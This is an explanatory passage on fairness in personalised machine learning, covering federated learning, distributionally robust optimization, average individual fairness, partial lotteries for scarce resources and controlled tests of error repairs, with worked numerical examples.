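A developer can adapt a speech recogniser to one speaker by training only a small part of the model on recordings whose transcripts the speaker has confirmed. The developer should keep some of these recordings out of training and give the speaker the adapted version only if it does better on them than the original. Training on the recogniser's own uncorrected transcripts instead may reinforce its mistakes. A language model can be adapted simply by adding examples of the person's earlier writing to the request.

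Adaptation requires personal data, which people may not want to share. Federated learning reduces this problem by training on each person's device and sending a central server only the changes to the model, though those changes can still reveal something about the data. Researchers call each device or site a client.

Even when every client has a personal model, the average can hide poor results for some clients. *From Classifier Heads to Encoder Prototypes* (2026) compared methods in 11 test configurations. FedBABU, a personalised method, had an average accuracy of 87.6% but only 55.3% for its worst client. FedAvg-SE averaged 83.4% but reached 77.0% for its worst client. A developer who looked only at averages would choose FedBABU, although its worst-client accuracy is about 22 percentage points lower.

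*Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that such gaps could grow if the model adapts to the style of prompt that most users write and serves the others less well. The paper proposes comparing the standard deviation of clients' results before and after training.

*Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) measures evenness with Jain's index, which equals 1 / (1 + variance / mean²) and is 1 when all clients get the same result. On a set of medical images, one shared model scored 0.945, a method that sorts clients into clusters scored 0.873, and the study's own method scored 0.958. Like the Gini coefficient, the index looks better when calculated from accuracy than from errors. For the underlying rates in the log, it would be 0.995 for accuracy and 0.35 for errors.

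### Training for the worst-served

Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimises the worst average loss across a set of mixes of the data. In group DRO, the developer divides the data into groups, and training gives more weight to whichever groups currently have the highest loss.

Hashimoto and colleagues use a version that needs no group labels. It ignores examples whose loss is below a threshold and weights the rest more heavily the further their loss exceeds it. In their autocomplete experiment, it raised the minority group's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and lowered the majority's only slightly.

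The loss of overall accuracy can be much larger. In a simulation in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2022), ordinary training reached an accuracy of about 90% for one group and 54% for the other, while DRO reached about 74% and 66%. If the first group made up 800 of 1,000 people who each faced one decision, DRO would prevent 24 errors in the smaller group and cause 128 in the larger one.

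DRO sometimes fails to help even the worst-served people. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) tested several forms of DRO for predicting deaths, long stays and readmissions from hospital records. With few exceptions, ordinary training on everyone's data gave the best results overall, for the worst-off group and for every other group. In *WILDS*, group DRO did no better than ordinary training at estimating the wealth of African villages from satellite images, either overall or on the worse of the urban and rural results. The training groups in that test were countries, so the method did not directly protect rural areas.

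*Ranking & Reweighting Improves Group Distributional Robustness* (2023) reports results by individual for the Amazon reviews. Compared with ordinary training, group DRO lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 70.7% and left accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile unchanged at 54.7%. The best of the other methods raised the tenth-percentile figure to 56.0%, which is one more correct rating with 75 reviews per person.

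One reason for such results is that large models can memorise the few training examples from a small group. Their loss on those examples then falls almost to zero, so extra weight has little effect, but the models may still fail on new examples from the group. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes this problem and notes that group DRO needs a group label for every training and validation example. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) found that plain DRO, which doesn't use group labels, sometimes did worse than ordinary training, although group DRO substantially helped minority groups in one experiment.

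DRO can also concentrate on mislabelled examples, because their loss stays high. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) mentions an earlier method that discards the examples with the highest loss, but this could remove the people the model serves worst. When one person has many high losses, it's safer to check their labels by hand than to discard their examples, because a labelling mistake is more likely to explain a single high loss than many.

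Papers on some newer methods report gains without a trade-off. *STaR-DRO* (2026) limits the extra weight given to high-loss groups. With the language model Llama-3.3-70B, it lowered loss in nearly every group, by an average of 34.4% relative to standard DRO, but its groups were categories of codes rather than people. *CRAFT* (2026) changes how a server combines clients' updates. Its results on FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset, are more relevant here because each client is a writer. It raised accuracy by 16.2% for the worst-served tenth of clients and by 4.2% for the best-served tenth, relative to the next-best method.

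### Average individual fairness

Kearns and colleagues make individual error rates part of the training goal. They average each person's error rate, pᵢ, over many classification tasks. Their definition, average individual fairness, requires a common rate γ such that

share of people with |pᵢ − γ| > α is at most β

If γ is 6%, α is 2 percentage points and β is 5%, at least 95% of people must have error rates between 4% and 8%. The definition puts no limit on the error rates of the other 5%. The concentrated system that always fails 20 of its 1,000 users satisfies the definition with γ = 0, α = 0 and β = 2%. An operator therefore has to set β below the share of people it wants to protect.

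The algorithm starts from a table of n people and m tasks with the correct answer in every cell. It looks for the classifiers with the lowest average error that keep everyone in the table within 2α of a common rate. Kearns and colleagues describe it as a game between a Learner and an Auditor:

1. The Auditor gives each person a weight wᵢ, which starts at zero.
2. The Learner trains one classifier for each task, counting an error on person i as 1/n + wᵢ. It also chooses the common rate for that round.
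3. The Auditor raises the weights of people whose error rates are too high and lowers the weights of those whose rates are too low.
4. After many rounds, the algorithm keeps all the classifiers and picks one at random for each decision.

If wᵢ falls below −1/n, an error on that person counts as a gain. The algorithm may therefore add errors for people whose error rates are unusually low. A fixed ceiling on everyone's error rate would avoid this, if the model can meet it.

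For a new task, the algorithm trains new classifiers with the stored weights, so someone must first supply the correct answers for the original n people. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result meets the definition for new people and tasks with limits of 6α and 2β. Halving α requires 16 times as many tasks and 64 times as many people, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 200 people and tolerances of 5 percentage points for both fairness and accuracy, the guarantee requires about 22 million rounds by their formula, but their experiments used 1,000.

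In the main experiment, the "individuals" were 200 US neighbourhoods, and the tasks were to predict 50 yes-or-no facts about each from 20 other variables. As the researchers reduced the permitted gap between the highest and lowest individual error rates, the average error rose.

They compared this increase in average error with the increase from a crude alternative, which replaces some predictions with coin tosses. If a share r of predictions are coin tosses, an error rate of pᵢ becomes (1 − r)pᵢ + r/2. Halving the gaps between people this way requires r = 1/2, which would raise an average error of 5% to 27.5%. For the same gap, the algorithm had a considerably lower average error, both on the neighbourhoods and on artificial data designed to disadvantage a quarter of the people. On new neighbourhoods and new tasks, both the error and the gap were larger than in training. But models with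 smaller gaps in training also had smaller gaps on the new data, so a developer could still use the training results to choose a balance between average error and the gap.

How much accuracy is lost depends on whether the model can do better for the people it serves worst. In the earlier example, the updated system had an error rate of 40% for 50 people and 1% for the other 950, an average of 2.95%. If nothing can lower the 40%, keeping everyone within 5 points of a common rate means raising the other 950 people's rate to at least 30%, and the average to at least 30.5%, without helping the 50. With β = 5%, the system already meets the definition, so nothing needs to change and the 50 still have a 40% error rate.

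Kearns and colleagues also give a version that equalises only false positives. A watchlist program that never reports a match would satisfy it but miss every true match, so the operator must limit missed matches as well.

### Random choices near the cutoff

Some decisions distribute a scarce good, such as jobs or places on a training course. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes allocating some of it by lottery. It argues that people with slightly weaker claims should still have a chance, and that scores are too uncertain to justify a sharp cutoff. For example, if 400 people apply for 100 places, the top 50 could get places directly and the next 100 enter a draw for the other 50, with better chances for higher scores.

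In their simulations with more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that lowered the expected share of successful choices by 2% cut the share of people rejected by every decision-maker by more than 20%. They also used Swiss records to choose which unemployed people should get help. The best quarter of predictions correctly identified people who stayed unemployed for at least a year about 63% of the time, and a partial lottery lowered that figure by only 0.8%.

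Another method lowered the success rate less at the same level of randomness. Jain and colleagues trained 11 models on different samples of the data, gave places to everyone all the models selected, and held a draw among those only some selected. With random forests, the success rate fell by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for a draw near the cutoff.

A lottery prevents repeated rejection only if each decision uses a new draw. If a vendor reuses one draw, as pymetrics reused game results, the same applicants lose every time. A lottery also doesn't help people who never enter the draw because the model wrongly gave them low scores.

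Several research funders already use partial lotteries. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) shows that small changes in scores can change people's chances abruptly. In its example, one proposal wins outright and two others each have a 50% chance of the second award. Raising a fourth proposal's score by one point brings it into the draw, which increases its chance from zero to a third and reduces the other two proposals' chances to a third. The paper proposes a lottery in which chances change gradually with the score.

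Hedden and Raghavan doubt that people with weaker claims are owed any chance. They answer the objection that the same people would then always win by arguing that getting a good usually reduces someone's need for it, so others will have the strongest claim next time. This assumes the system measures claims correctly, but a person it keeps underrating may never be ranked first. *Fairness and randomness in decision-making* (Vredenburgh, 2025) defends lotteries even for unequal claims, with an argument aimed at arbitrary, highly standardised criteria.

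Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries in criminal justice because each defendant's case must be judged on its own, not against others. The same reasoning applies to border checks and diagnoses. Random answers in these settings would spread errors across more people without sharing out anything scarce.

### How much people improve without a repair

Regression to the mean can make a useless repair look effective, because people chosen for their bad results tend to improve anyway. Suppose the average error rate μ is 5%, the intraclass correlation ρ is 0.1, and someone had errors on 5 of n = 20 occasions, an observed rate of 25%.

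Observed rates vary between people because of real differences and luck. Real differences contribute ρμ(1 − μ), or 0.00475, to the variance. Luck contributes (1 − ρ)μ(1 − μ)/n, or 0.00214. The share due to real differences is therefore 0.00475 / 0.00689, or 69%, as the Spearman–Brown formula also gave. The best linear prediction keeps only this share of the person's distance from the average:

expected rate = 5% + 0.69 × (25% − 5%) = 18.8%

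The beta-binomial model gives the same result. This person can expect 3.8 errors in the next 20 occasions, so a repair that did nothing would appear to prevent a quarter of the errors. A repair that really halved the error rate would appear to cut it by 62%, from 25% to 9.4%. Shorter records exaggerate the error rate more. Someone with two errors in five occasions has an observed rate of 40% but an expected rate of 17.5%.

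### A test that can detect a real improvement

To separate the effect of a repair from this natural improvement, the analyst needs a control group. The analyst sets a rule for who qualifies, such as five or more errors in 20 occasions, then randomly assigns half of those people to get the repair now and the rest to get it later. Both groups should improve equally by chance, so the difference between them measures the effect of the repair. An operator that already knows a record is wrong should correct it immediately rather than leave it wrong for the sake of a control group.

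In the example log, 40 people qualify. With 20 people in each group and 20 new occasions per person, the test would have a nearly 90% chance of detecting a halving of error rates. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-quarter reduction, it would need about 80 people in each group, which would require a log of about 4,000 people.

The comparison must use fresh occasions, because luck on the earlier ones helped determine who qualified. New decisions based on a stored score don't count. The analyst should also leave out any data used to adapt or retrain the model. Both groups should have a similar mix of tasks, and the people marking the results shouldn't know who got the repair.

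If a repair changes the shared model, the test must also count the people it newly harms. The operator can give the new version to a random half of users and compare them with the other half. Even without a change, about 12 of the 563 people who had no errors in the log would have three or more in their next 20 occasions, so only an excess over the control group is evidence of harm. Running both versions on the same inputs makes the comparison more precise. A test of a security check should also include known true matches and impostors, because a gate that opened for everyone would look perfect if the test counted only the genuine travellers it rejected.

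The analyst also has to follow up people who stop using the system, since the repair may have failed them. Suppose 5 of the 20 people who got a repair leave, and the other 15 have an error rate of 12%, compared with 24% in the control group. If the five who left would have had a rate of 40%, the true average for the repaired group is 19%, so the repair lowered the rate by 5 percentage points, not 12. The analyst should count everyone in the group to which they were assigned, and pay those who left to complete some test occasions. A check several months later would show whether a new watchlist entry or model update has brought the failures back.
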